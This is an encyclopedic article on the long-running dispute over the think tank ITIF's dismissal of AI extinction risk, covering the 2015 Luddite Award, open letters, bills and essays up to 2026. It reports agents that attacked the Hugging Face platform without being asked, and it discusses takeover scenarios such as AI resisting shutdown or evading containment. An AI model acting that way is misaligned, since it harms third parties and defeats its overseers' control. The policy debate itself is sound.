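# The dispute over ITIF's dismissal of AI existential risk

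## ITIF and the 2015 Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a technology policy think tank in Washington, D.C. Since 2015 it has argued that warnings of human extinction from artificial intelligence are unfounded and harmful. In January 2016 it gave its annual Luddite Award, a mock honour for opponents of innovation, to the people behind such warnings, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. AI researchers, journalists and computing professionals objected. The dispute has resurfaced several times since, usually when a prominent group has asked the industry to slow down.

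The dispute is about existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This is much narrower than AI risk in general, which includes harms that don't endanger the species, such as a system that helps a thief break into a bank. ITIF accepts that some worries about AI are legitimate, but it disputes the claim about extinction and the policies that people base on it.

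### The organisation

Robert D. Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and ran it for two decades. When it announced the 2015 nominees, ITIF (2015) described itself as an independent, nonprofit and nonpartisan institute whose mission is to promote policies that "accelerate innovation and boost productivity". Two former members of the House of Representatives, Pennsylvania Republican Philip English and Wisconsin Democrat Ron Kind, chair its board. ITIF (2023) announced Kind's appointment in November 2023. ITIF also calls itself the world's top-ranked think tank for science and technology policy, based on a University of Pennsylvania index.

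In September 2025, ITIF (2025) announced that Atkinson would retire at the end of April 2026. Daniel Castro succeeded him on 4 May 2026 (ITIF 2026). Castro had joined ITIF in 2007 and risen to vice president. According to his official biography, ITIF's *Daniel Castro*, he founded and still directs the Center for Data Innovation, the ITIF centre that publishes much of its work on AI. Earlier in his career, he audited computer security at federal agencies for the Government Accountability Office.

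ITIF works on many fields besides AI, including broadband, antitrust, trade, clean energy and the life sciences. Its topic page, *Artificial Intelligence*, emphasises the adoption of new technology throughout the economy more than its invention. For an organisation with that aim, public fear of a technology is harmful in itself, and Atkinson's complaint in 2015 was largely about that harm.

### What the "alarmists" had said

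Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, supplied much of the dispute's vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, though definitions vary.

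The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) quotes the summary of Bostrom in ITIF's report on the nominees. According to that summary, the goals of AI will cease to be compatible with those of humans, and superintelligent machines "will seek to enslave or exterminate us". The claim about enslavement and extermination is a loose paraphrase. Bostrom's argument requires only a very capable system with a badly chosen goal and people who stand in the way of that goal, not machines that hate anyone. Researchers call the problem of making an AI system pursue its designers' intended aims "alignment".

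Hawking's warning was shorter and reached far more people. He told the BBC in December 2014 that thinking machines could "spell the end of the human race", a remark that IBTimes UK (2015) repeated in its story on the nominations. He argued that a machine able to redesign itself would improve at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, had said that superintelligent machines could be a greater threat than nuclear weapons, and had likened work on AI to "summoning the demon". Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, had also urged caution, but he is a marginal figure in the affair. IBTimes UK and the Kurzweil Library both list him with the alarmists, while ITIF's press release names only Musk and Hawking.

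None of those three men was an AI researcher, but two open letters from the same year suggest that the worry extended beyond the famous outsiders in the headlines.

### The two open letters of 2015

Both letters came through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, and several people signed both. Press reports often treat them as one letter, although they asked for quite different things.

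The first letter grew out of a conference on the future of AI that the institute held in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015. On 11 January the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge announced that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists as signatories Stuart Russell of Berkeley; Tom Dietterich, then president of the field's main scholarly association; Microsoft's research director Eric Horvitz; and all three co-founders of Google DeepMind. Bostrom, Hawking and Musk also signed.

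The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called for research on how to reap the benefits of AI, which it said could be huge, "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), who published the same letter in *AI Magazine* at the end of the year, wanted work from economics, law and philosophy as well as from computer security and AI itself, and said there were concrete research directions to pursue immediately. They did not propose to ban or slow anything. Musk announced a $10 million gift for grants to carry out this research four days after the letter appeared, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

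The second letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), did call for a ban. Its organisers released it on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The letter defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. This definition includes an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who match a description, but not a cruise missile or a drone whose remote pilot makes every targeting decision.

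The signatories argued that such weapons were feasible within years, not decades, and that unlike nuclear weapons they would need no rare or expensive materials. They warned that if one major power pressed ahead, others would follow, mass production would make the weapons cheap, and they would reach the black market and then terrorists and dictators. They proposed a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". An early copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015) records 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from researchers in AI and robotics. Russell, Musk, Hawking and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed this letter too.

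The July text does not mention superintelligence or human extinction. It does warn, as ITIF might, that AI weapons could provoke a public backlash that "curtails" AI's "future societal benefits".

Press coverage was considerably confused. In *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, published in *The Independent* on the day of the result, Bolton (2016) wrote that the weapons letter had warned of a superintelligence turning on its creators, and took both of ITIF's AI nominations as a veiled reference to its signatories. Gizmodo Australia was more careful, linking the "apocalypse" nomination to the January letter and the "killer robots" nomination to the July one. But it described the January letter as a warning that AI might escape human control and become an apocalyptic threat, which is much stronger than the letter's phrase "potential pitfalls".

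### How the award worked

The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and "Luddite" has become a label for any opponent of technology. ITIF uses "neo-Luddism" for present-day ideas and policies that it says obstruct innovation. In its summary of the nominations, ITIF (2015) argued that neo-Luddites have replaced the sledgehammer with something more powerful, "bad ideas", which they use to persuade the public and policymakers that innovation causes social problems when, in ITIF's view, it solves them. Under this deliberately broad definition, a person can be a neo-Luddite without opposing any particular machine.

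ITIF had also run the award for 2014, announcing the results in January 2015. Its list of neo-Luddite targets included genetically modified organisms, smart electric meters and big data, but did not mention AI (ITIF, 2015). The winners were four states (Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas) that had stopped Musk's company Tesla from selling cars directly to the public. In the 2015 award, ITIF counted Musk himself among the offenders.

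For 2015 ITIF published ten nominees on 21 December and opened an online poll. The first entry was "alarmists" who touted an AI apocalypse. The second, quite separate, was the campaign for a ban on "killer robots", where ITIF named Hawking again, this time alongside the linguist Noam Chomsky. The other eight had nothing to do with AI risk:

- Vermont and other states, for limits on automatic licence plate readers
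- Europe, China and others, for siding with taxi drivers against car-sharing passengers
- the US paper industry, for its opposition to electronic labelling
- California's governor, for a veto of radio-frequency (RFID) tags in driver's licences
- Wyoming, for "effectively outlawing citizen science"
- the Federal Communications Commission, for limits on broadband innovation
- the Center for Food Safety, for its fight against genetically modified food
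- Ohio and other states, for bans on red light cameras

Some of these eight entries look like disputes about surveillance, and others like an established trade defending itself against a newcomer. But each involved a specific product or practice that somebody was restricting or wanted to restrict, and so did the entry on the weapons campaigners. The AI alarmists are the exception, because ITIF criticized them for what they had said and the effect it might have on support for research.

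The poll stayed open for about a month. On 19 January 2016 ITIF announced that the alarmists had won with 27 percent of the vote, and described them as "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries". Atkinson added that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite. He called them pioneers of science and technology, but he said they had done the public a disservice because panic could discourage investment in AI.

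The alarmists' 27 percent shows that the nomination appealed to some voters, but it is not evidence of what the public thought of AI, still less of whether the warnings were right. The poll was open and online, so it recorded the views of people who had heard of ITIF's award and cared enough to vote. The alarmists did well among them, since an even split among the ten entries would have given each 10 percent, but nearly three in four voters chose something else. ITIF's announcement gives neither the number of votes nor the shares of the other nine entries.

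Gizmodo Australia objected to the AI nomination before the result was known. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a later blog post for computing professionals, criticized the whole idea of the prize.

### Later occasions for the dispute

Three later episodes gave both sides fresh cause to argue.

The Future of Life Institute published another open letter, the pause letter, on 22 March 2023. It asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. This went well beyond either letter of 2015. The January signatories had wanted more research alongside development, and the July signatories had wanted a ban on one military use.

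In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement. It states in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no policy proposal, such as a pause or a law, so a person could sign it and still oppose the pause letter.

The third episode began on 12 September 2026, and this time the call came from the heads of the companies that build the most advanced systems. That morning Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to target.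 Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet, a catastrophe that would cost hundreds of billions of dollars but would not in itself cause extinction.

Amodei proposed three steps: first, outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each leading company; second, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries; and third, an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said explicitly that this was not a halt to training. He saw little merit in the 2023 proposal because, he argued, the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, so extra time would have helped little.

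*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk endorsed the essay about an hour after it appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman at half past twelve, and Hassabis in the evening. Musk and Hassabis had both signed the two letters of 2015. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), did not take the essay at face value and read it as a case for concentrating economic power in Anthropic. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles to any coordinated slowdown.

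On 16 September, four days after Amodei's first essay, ITIF published Castro's "The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress". Castro made a similar argument in *National Review* the next day. Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which offers principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic had done voluntarily.

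## The case ITIF and its allies make

ITIF has always argued that the danger of extinction is remote or unproven and that talk about it does harm now. Since 2015 its writers have stopped claiming that dangerous AI must be far off. They still argue that alarm does harm, but they now stress losing ground to China rather than losing research money.

### More like a century than a decade

In December 2015, Atkinson argued mainly that fully autonomous machines were too far off to worry about. *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*, Price's story for *The Guardian*, quotes his argument at length. Atkinson wrote that anyone who expected the AI that people then knew, such as IBM's Watson and the Nest thermostat, to take over the world had misunderstood what AI is. He allowed that people could debate whether machines would ever become fully autonomous. But he put the prospect "more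 like a century than a decade" away, so he thought it was too early to worry about Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

Atkinson thought the harm came through politics. He asked what legislator would want a reputation as godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race. The Kurzweil Library records his fear that a continuing campaign against AI could "dry up funding for AI research", except for research on how to control it. That exception is awkward for ITIF, because the January 2015 letter had asked for roughly that kind of research. Atkinson didn't object to safety work as such. ITIF's *Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Win Luddite Award as AI Alarmists* (2016) reproduces his comment to CNET that it was "not inappropriate" to call for safe and responsible development. "The problem is their tone scares people," he said.

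In June 2016 ITIF published a longer report on five "myths" about AI. Extinction came last, after mass unemployment, the decline of human skills, the end of privacy, and bias. ITIF compared AI systems to "shovels or tractors", tools that people use to make their lives better, and argued that slower development would greatly hold back progress in incomes, health care and the environment.

*5 Myths About The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*, a HuffPost summary for general readers, gives ITIF's reasons for dismissing extinction. ITIF argued that growth in the power of silicon chips was slowing and that progress in AI outside deep learning was "relatively modest". Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, is the technique behind GPT-4 and its successors, so progress there turned out to matter more than the modest progress elsewhere. ITIF also argued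 that computers and human minds are completely different systems, and that even major advances were unlikely to give a machine human imagination or adaptability. It cited the MIT computer scientist Rodney Brooks, who thinks that when people see a machine perform well, they wrongly credit it with general competence.

ITIF's last reason is about incentives and doesn't depend on a forecast. It argued that even if human-level machines were possible, they would stay under human control "because we would never build them unless they are largely safe". On this view, the market rejects products whose dangers outweigh their benefits, and AI is no exception. This reasoning only works if builders can tell a safe machine from an unsafe one in time.

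By 2019 ITIF had turned its objection into a general rule for policy. Its *Don’t Put Artificial Barriers on Artificial Intelligence Out of Fear* (2019) announced a report, co-written by Castro, that argued against applying the precautionary principle to AI. Under that principle, roughly, governments restrict a technology until its makers show that it is safe. ITIF prefers an "innovation principle", under which governments allow new technology by default and deal with problems as they appear. Castro complained that some policies were too focused on "hypothetical worst-case scenarios".

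### The tech panic cycle

Castro replied to the March 2023 pause letter on 29 March in *The Sky Is Not Falling*. He wrote that the signatories had "no evidence" that advanced language models posed an unprecedented existential risk, and he called their comparison of such models with human cloning and eugenics outrageous. He argued that a pause would let China gain an advantage, and that for most people the real risk was that AI would arrive too late to improve their health care or prevent accidents at work and on the road. ITIF had already described the harm of delay in 2016, and Castro now presented delay as the main danger.

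A month later he and a colleague offered a theory of why so many people were alarmed. Grady and Castro, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, argue that fear of a new technology follows a predictable course, the tech panic cycle, in four stages:

1. Trusting Beginnings: only inventors and specialists know the tool, and fear is low. Alarmists then start to warn of harms, mostly imaginary ones, since hardly anyone has used the tool yet.
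2. Rising Panic: threatened industries, journalists and politicians repeat the warnings, and fear climbs to a "height of hysteria".
3. Deflating Fears: the public takes up the tool, finds it useful and stops believing the doomsayers.
4. Moving On: the tool becomes ordinary, people mock the old predictions, and the alarmists find a newer technology to worry about.

Recorded sound is probably their best example. Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, and the next year *The New York Times* warned that people would no longer dare to speak freely at home. Panic took hold once some artists could make a living entirely from their records. In 1906 the composer John Philip Sousa predicted the decline of singing. In the 1920s newspapers blamed jazz for delinquency, suicide and murder, and a Heidelberg physician blamed it for tooth decay. The American Federation of Musicians tried to limit the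 playing of records on the radio, and in 1942 it banned its members from recording. By then, according to a study of 796 American stations, records filled 55.9 percent of the airtime given to music. In a poll, 73 percent of Americans wanted legal action against the union. The union agreed to wind down the ban in return for royalties, and the fears subsided.

Grady and Castro accept that some worries about technology are justified. They think Sousa had a legitimate point about composers' rights, and that society and markets often adapt to reduce real risks. They object that exaggerated fears draw attention away from fears that somebody could do something about. Their other two precedents, printed books and films, are also media. People feared all three for what the public might read, hear or see, and nobody expected any of them to act by itself.

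In May 2023, Grady and Castro placed generative AI at the Rising Panic stage, short of the peak. Italy's data protection authority had banned ChatGPT, EU lawmakers were drafting special rules for text generators, and more than 25,000 people had signed the pause letter. They advised lawmakers to hold off on any regulation aimed directly at generative AI until the hysteria passed.

They also questioned the motives of people who warn about AI. They argued that alarm attracts donations, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for predicting that superhuman AI will end humanity. His nonprofit received nearly $15 million from the funder Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020. They also noted that Musk had created a rival AI laboratory within a month of the pause letter. These facts may help explain why people speak up, but they have no bearing on whether the warnings are true.

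### Two answers in 2023

The extinction statement, which followed the same month, was harder to attribute to outsiders or fundraisers because many of its signatories had built the technology. David Moschella, a non-resident senior fellow at ITIF, admitted this in ITIF's *There’s Little Evidence for Today’s AI Alarmism* (2023). His first reaction was that the experts must be seeing something he didn't. He then followed their media appearances and heard only familiar fears, including a surprising amount about students cheating on essays.

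Moschella's main target was the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He argued that a virus is something to contain or eradicate, while AI is a valuable tool that people want to use. He also said the response to Covid-19 wasn't an encouraging model, because the World Health Organization had given in to political pressure and American health officials had sent mixed messages. He doubted that anyone would want similarly powerful bodies in charge of AI. He said AI isn't primarily a military technology, and he saw no sense in trying to stop its spread as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. He expected AI-enabled missiles and drones to become part of the existing standoff between nuclear powers, in which each side holds back for fear of being destroyed in return.

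Moschella thought climate change was a much better comparison, and found it curious that the statement left it out. People use both fossil fuels and AI widely and benefit greatly from them, and the harms typically build up over years. Decades of scientific panels and summits had produced gradual change on climate, and he expected and wanted the same for AI. By choosing this comparison, he accepted that AI's downsides could be very large, and he disagreed with the signatories mostly about speed.

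Moschella then listed twelve common fears about AI and answered them one by one, on the theory that AI becomes less scary once people address specific threats separately. He offered remedies for many of them, including better data for biased systems, detection software for deepfakes, and hotlines and treaties for autonomous weapons. He offered none for the two fears that bear most directly on extinction. He wrote that general machine intelligence beyond the human level "won't happen for a very long time, if ever", and that the idea that AI will turn against people is "the stuff of science fiction".

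In a statement on jobs for a Senate forum that year, Atkinson wrote more bluntly that it was as if a "collective panic" had swept a large share of "experts", a word he put in quotation marks.

Hodan Omaar, a senior policy analyst at ITIF, was more conciliatory at another Senate forum, held on 6 December 2023 on "doomsday scenarios". Omaar (2023) began by describing how very advanced AI might in theory cause an existential catastrophe. Its makers might build a system that behaves in unintended and harmful ways, such as by launching weapons. A terrorist group or rogue state might use it to design a pathogen. Or it might upset the balance between nuclear powers, for instance by locating one side's retaliatory forces.

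Omaar compared the fear of "God-like AI", a phrase from the investor Ian Hogarth, with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Scott Thomas had given the idea some support in 2001, when they wrote that such colliders would be "black hole factories" if space has extra dimensions. The machine produced no dangerous black hole, and Omaar argued that it would have been misguided to halt physics research because of the possibility.

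So far this resembles the tech panic argument, but Moschella had concluded from the lack of evidence that there was time to wait, while Omaar concluded that somebody should prepare. The absence of a catastrophe, Omaar wrote, doesn't mean that policymakers should ignore potential risks. Some experts warn about AGI, others dismiss the warnings, and policymakers can't know which group is right, so they have to "contend with the potential risks of AGI".

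Omaar proposed a Search for Artificial General Intelligence (SAGI) Institute, modeled on the SETI Institute, a nonprofit that looks for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence and started with a government grant. The new institute would agree on a definition of AGI, perhaps with several levels, and develop tests for it. It would also settle in advance whom to notify, and how, if anyone built AGI, but Omaar gave it no power to stop anyone. Companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to it. Omaar preferred this to a scientific panel like the one on climate change, because research on AI safety was still so young that a panel might reach only a brittle consensus.

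### Bills in California, and a book

The next dispute was over SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most capable models to guard against existential threats, whether from systems that go rogue or from people who use them to build biological or nuclear weapons. ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) objected within weeks that the bill would hamper American innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

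Castro welcomed the veto in ITIF's *Governor Newsom’s Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024). He said the bill's safety measures "lacked an evidence-based foundation" and praised Newsom for signing narrower laws on deepfakes instead. He also argued that no single state should write the rules for AI. He warned that conflicting state laws would hamper American firms while China advanced, and said Congress should override state legislation before California tried again.

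California tried again in 2025 with an AI safety law. It covers companies that train systems with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps of a computer, and requires them to notify the state before they release new or updated models. *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right* (2025), from the Center for Data Innovation, is less hostile than its title. The centre found "some merits" in the law and thought the same provisions at the federal level could have been "imperfect but genuine progress". ITIF had objected to the safety measures themselves in SB 1047, whereas its main complaint about the 2025 law was that a state had adopted it.

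In May 2024, between the two bills, Atkinson and Moschella published *Technology Fears and Scapegoats*, which disputes 40 supposed myths about subjects ranging from Big Tech and privacy to political polarisation and automation. According to ITIF's *New Book Debunks 40 Myths About Privacy, Jobs, AI* (2024), they want to restore the West's faith in technological progress. They see fear of AI as a symptom of lost confidence in technology as a whole, which helps to explain why a think tank with little interest in the technical side of alignment keeps writing about extinction.

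Calls for a ban on superintelligence grew louder in late 2025. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, Castro (2025) responded that these calls rested on "speculation, not evidence", and that current systems were "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". Instead of a ban, he proposed monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems.

### Castro's case in 2026

By 2026 ITIF accepted that AI had made at least one danger worse. When advanced models became better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, Castro told Inside AI Policy, "The cyber threat is real". But he wanted American companies to use AI-based defences against it, and ITIF (2026) opposed new controls on the models.

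Castro's fullest statement on extinction is his 16 September essay for the Center for Data Innovation, *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. It followed Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development, but Castro began with the views of two other people from Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned, warning that the people who build advanced AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent.

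Castro argued that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction have no empirical basis. No AI system has become an autonomous, self-improving agent with its own goal of eliminating humans, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate. No one has an empirical model for estimating the probability of extinction from the abilities of today's systems, either. This argument applies equally to low and high estimates, and Castro didn't offer a lower figure of his own.

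He argued instead that extinction depends on a long chain of assumptions, with five steps:

1. AI becomes vastly more capable than it is now.
2. It acquires or develops aims that conflict with human interests.
3. It gains enough autonomy and resources to pursue them.
4. People fail to notice or contain what it is doing.
5. It overcomes whatever technical, institutional and physical obstacles remain.

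Castro wrote that researchers have demonstrated parts of this chain in controlled settings, but that there is little evidence the whole sequence will occur in the real world.

The length of the chain matters because the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. If each of the five steps has a 50 percent chance, the product is about 3 percent. To reach Hubinger's 10 percent, each step needs a probability of about 63 percent. But the steps aren't independent. A vastly more capable system would presumably be better at hiding and at getting around obstacles, so anyone who accepts the first step should give the later ones higher odds. A long chain is a reason to ask for evidence for every step, but it doesn't by itself make the outcome improbable.

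Castro still saw a role for governments. He wrote that uncertainty about a potential catastrophe is exactly what justifies research, and he listed tests for dangerous capabilities, better containment and monitoring, and work on alignment. He disagreed with Amodei about the pace of development. A more capable system can do more damage, he argued, but it may also be better at recognising dangerous actions, following constraints and detecting attacks. It could also give researchers better tools to find security holes, test safeguards and study how models work inside. A slowdown might therefore delay advances needed to make AI safe. Amodei had made a related point against the pause proposed in 2023, but in 2026 he favoured a slower pace. Castro claims only that more capable AI could help, and that nobody has shown that it must become harder to control.

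The essay also abandons ITIF's oldest argument, that superintelligence is far off. Atkinson had written of a century in 2015, and Moschella of "a very long time, if ever" in 2023. Castro still pointed out that driverless cars work only within defined conditions, household robots can do little, and AI struggles in open-ended real-world settings, but he added that these limits "do not mean that superintelligence is impossible or distant". Without the claim that it is distant, ITIF has to rely on the lack of evidence for the danger and on the cost of the proposed remedies.

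ITIF's response to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, focused mainly on the cost. The bill would outlaw the development of superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules. Its definition of superintelligence covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to AGI than to what Bostrom meant by the term.

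In ITIF's statement, Castro called the ban a profound mistake that would sacrifice medical, scientific and economic gains because of predictions about what AI might become. He argued that China would not stop just because the United States did, so a ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage while "doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". If he is right, the argument should also trouble people who take extinction seriously, because a dangerous system built in China would be no safer for Americans than one built at home. The argument has less force against an international agreement, such as the one Amodei wants to attempt, than against a ban by one country.

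### The allies

Several other think tanks make much the same case. In April 2023 Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute wrote an op-ed against the pause letter with Brent Orrell of the conservative American Enterprise Institute and Chris Meserole of Brookings. All three had served on a U.S. Chamber of Commerce commission on AI. In the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* they argued, like Castro, that a pause would delay medical advances and weaken democracies against China. As a precedent, they cited the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its own programme. They also relied more heavily than Castro on existing law, arguing that consumer protection, civil rights statutes, product recalls and the courts already govern AI and can produce new rules as actual problems arise.

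The R Street Institute shares ITIF's dislike of state legislation. In *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, it called on Congress to step in when almost 50 AI bills were pending in California. The Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, makes its own version of the panic argument in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, noting that the public first met ChatGPT soon after a Google engineer claimed that a chatbot had feelings. Grady and Castro also used that episode.

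The view also has support outside groups that exist to promote innovation. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, groups AI extinction with the population bomb and peak oil as disasters that never came, and asks only why people who should know better make such claims. The Foundation for American Innovation was more receptive to safety rules, and opposed SB 1047 mainly because of the bill's vague scope. Its *California’s Push to Regulate AI Goes Too Far* says that a bill that only required safety tests and reports on the very largest models, for the most severe risks, would have been "perfectly sensible".

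ITIF differs from the 2023 op-ed chiefly in what it wants from government. The op-ed called for no new public money. ITIF has wanted it from the start. Atkinson complained in 2015 that fear would make legislators less willing to pay for research. In its statement on the Sanders–Casar bill, ITIF said that Congress should keep strengthening work on safety and security. Castro went further in his 2026 essay, *America Is Building AI Guardrails, But Where Is the Road Forward?*, and called for a national AI strategy like the 2010 federal broadband plan. It would pick perhaps ten sectors, set targets for AI adoption in each and fund demonstration projects. As a precedent, he cited the roughly $40 billion Washington spent moving the country to electronic health records.

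In that essay Castro accepted that the risks of AI, including that it might "go rogue", deserve serious attention, but he opposed both pauses and holding back new frontier models. He also repeated, in milder words, Atkinson's complaint of eleven years earlier that political leaders who describe AI in dystopian terms can discourage the investment and adoption that would let people benefit from it.

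## What the critics answered, and ITIF's replies

AI researchers were arguing with ITIF about human extinction before any of them was nominated. ITIF invited several of them to Washington six months before it published its list of nominees.

### The panel of June 2015

On 30 June 2015 ITIF asked four researchers and Atkinson whether superintelligent computers threaten humanity. Stuart Russell and Nate Soares were the most worried. Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit Yudkowsky had founded. The other two researchers were Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon and Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech.

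Russell argued that machines able to make their own decisions must share human values or they could be dangerous, especially if they worked out how to avoid being turned off. InsideSources quotes his complaint that there was "not nearly enough work" on making sure AI isn't a threat. ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* reports that he expected that work to be hard, partly because people who can't agree on their own values will struggle to specify the right goals for a machine. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reports that he compared AI to climate change and nuclear weapons because the damage from each can become irreversible past a certain point. Eight years later, Moschella also compared AI to climate change, but his reason was that the harms build up slowly.

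Soares said that if researchers thought AI had even a five percent chance of wiping out the human race, that would be "a huge frickin' deal". Five percent of the seven billion or so people then alive is 350 million, so even a small chance of extinction outweighs almost any ordinary disaster. But the argument doesn't justify the five percent figure, and Castro said in 2026 that nobody has an empirical basis for such figures. Soares also told the panel that he wasn't asking anyone to stop working on AI. He complained that billions of dollars a year went into making machines more capable and very little into making them conform to human goals.

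Veloso's view was closer to Atkinson's. She doubted that anyone would soon combine language, planning and other skills in a single machine, and said that every technology, even a hair dryer, carries some danger. She still wanted more money for research on building protections into AI. Arkin called AI researchers "an arrogant crew" who needed outside help. He suggested afterwards that applicants for National Science Foundation grants should explain the social implications of their work, though he didn't want an ethics panel to review what they wrote.

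Atkinson wanted to double or triple AI research and supported spending on safety too, but he scolded his fellow panelists for earlier statements that, in his view, suggested to policymakers and the media that "we could all die". FedScoop reports that he also accused some of them of advocating Luddism. So nobody on the panel opposed AI research or safety research, and they disagreed about whether talking about the worst case would help or hurt. Atkinson's position is difficult in practice because researchers who ask for public money to prevent a disaster have to say what the disaster is.

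### Russell and Tegmark's response

On 24 December 2015, three days after ITIF published its nominees, Russell and Tegmark (2015) answered at length in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute, so he was defending his own organisation's letters.

Russell and Tegmark first objected to the label "Luddite". They pointed out that Alan Turing, who founded computer science, and Norbert Wiener, who founded control theory, had warned that superhuman machines could be a problem for humanity. If those two are Luddites along with Gates and Musk, they wrote, "then the word has lost its meaning". They added that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed their agenda in the two open letters. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person could sign the July letter out of worry about armed drones and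 have no opinion on superintelligence. They also said that the movement wanted AI research to continue, not to slow down. That was a fair account of the January letter, but it no longer described the institute's aims once the institute asked for a pause in 2023.

ITIF partly withdrew the Luddite label in January, when Atkinson granted that Musk and Hawking weren't Luddites themselves (ITIF, 2016). He found it ironic that hardly anyone had invested as much as Musk in advancing AI, including research to make it safe. But he said that the two men had "given aid and comfort" to a growing neo-Luddite impulse, and that remarks like Musk's about summoning the demon were two steps back. The announcement doesn't mention Turing, Wiener, Russell or Tegmark. After this concession, ITIF was objecting to the effect of the warnings rather than the beliefs of the people who gave them, and it offered no evidence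 of that effect.

On autonomous weapons, Russell and Tegmark compared the signatories of the July letter to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons. They argued that those bans hadn't stopped biology and chemistry from flourishing, and that they hadn't harmed American security, a point President Nixon had stressed when he proposed the Biological Weapons Convention. ITIF had argued in its award text, which Gizmodo quotes, that robots would reduce the risk to soldiers and might also reduce civilian deaths if their makers could program them to attack only known combatants.

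ITIF doesn't seem to have answered the comparison at the time. In 2023 Moschella came close to accepting it when he wrote in his ITIF essay that conventions on landmines, biological weapons and chemical weapons had established norms that reduce risks. The R Street op-ed of the same year cited the biological weapons treaty as a warning, because the Soviet Union ignored it. Both lessons can be right, because a ban can leave a science unharmed and still fail to restrain a government that cheats.

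Russell and Tegmark also disputed Atkinson's claim that it "should not be debatable" that fully autonomous machines were a long way off. They replied that scientific questions are debatable by definition, and that AI researchers in recent surveys had given dates ranging from never to not very far off. Atkinson had heard a similarly wide range in June, when members of his own panel estimated that superhuman machines were 5 to 150 years away. Russell and Tegmark also complained that ITIF had given no argument for its forecast. ITIF's June 2016 report later supplied arguments about the slowing growth of chip power and the limits of machines, which were ITIF's fullest answer to any of their points.

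The critics were less fair to Atkinson on safety research. They said ITIF considered such research unnecessary and counterproductive, although Atkinson had backed it on the panel and would again in January. Their better argument was that the hardest questions may take decades to answer, so researchers should start decades before anyone needs the answers. This holds even if Atkinson was right that the danger was a century away, and ITIF had no real answer to it. Omaar (2023) later reasoned similarly in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, proposing to prepare for AGI before experts agreed on whether it was coming.

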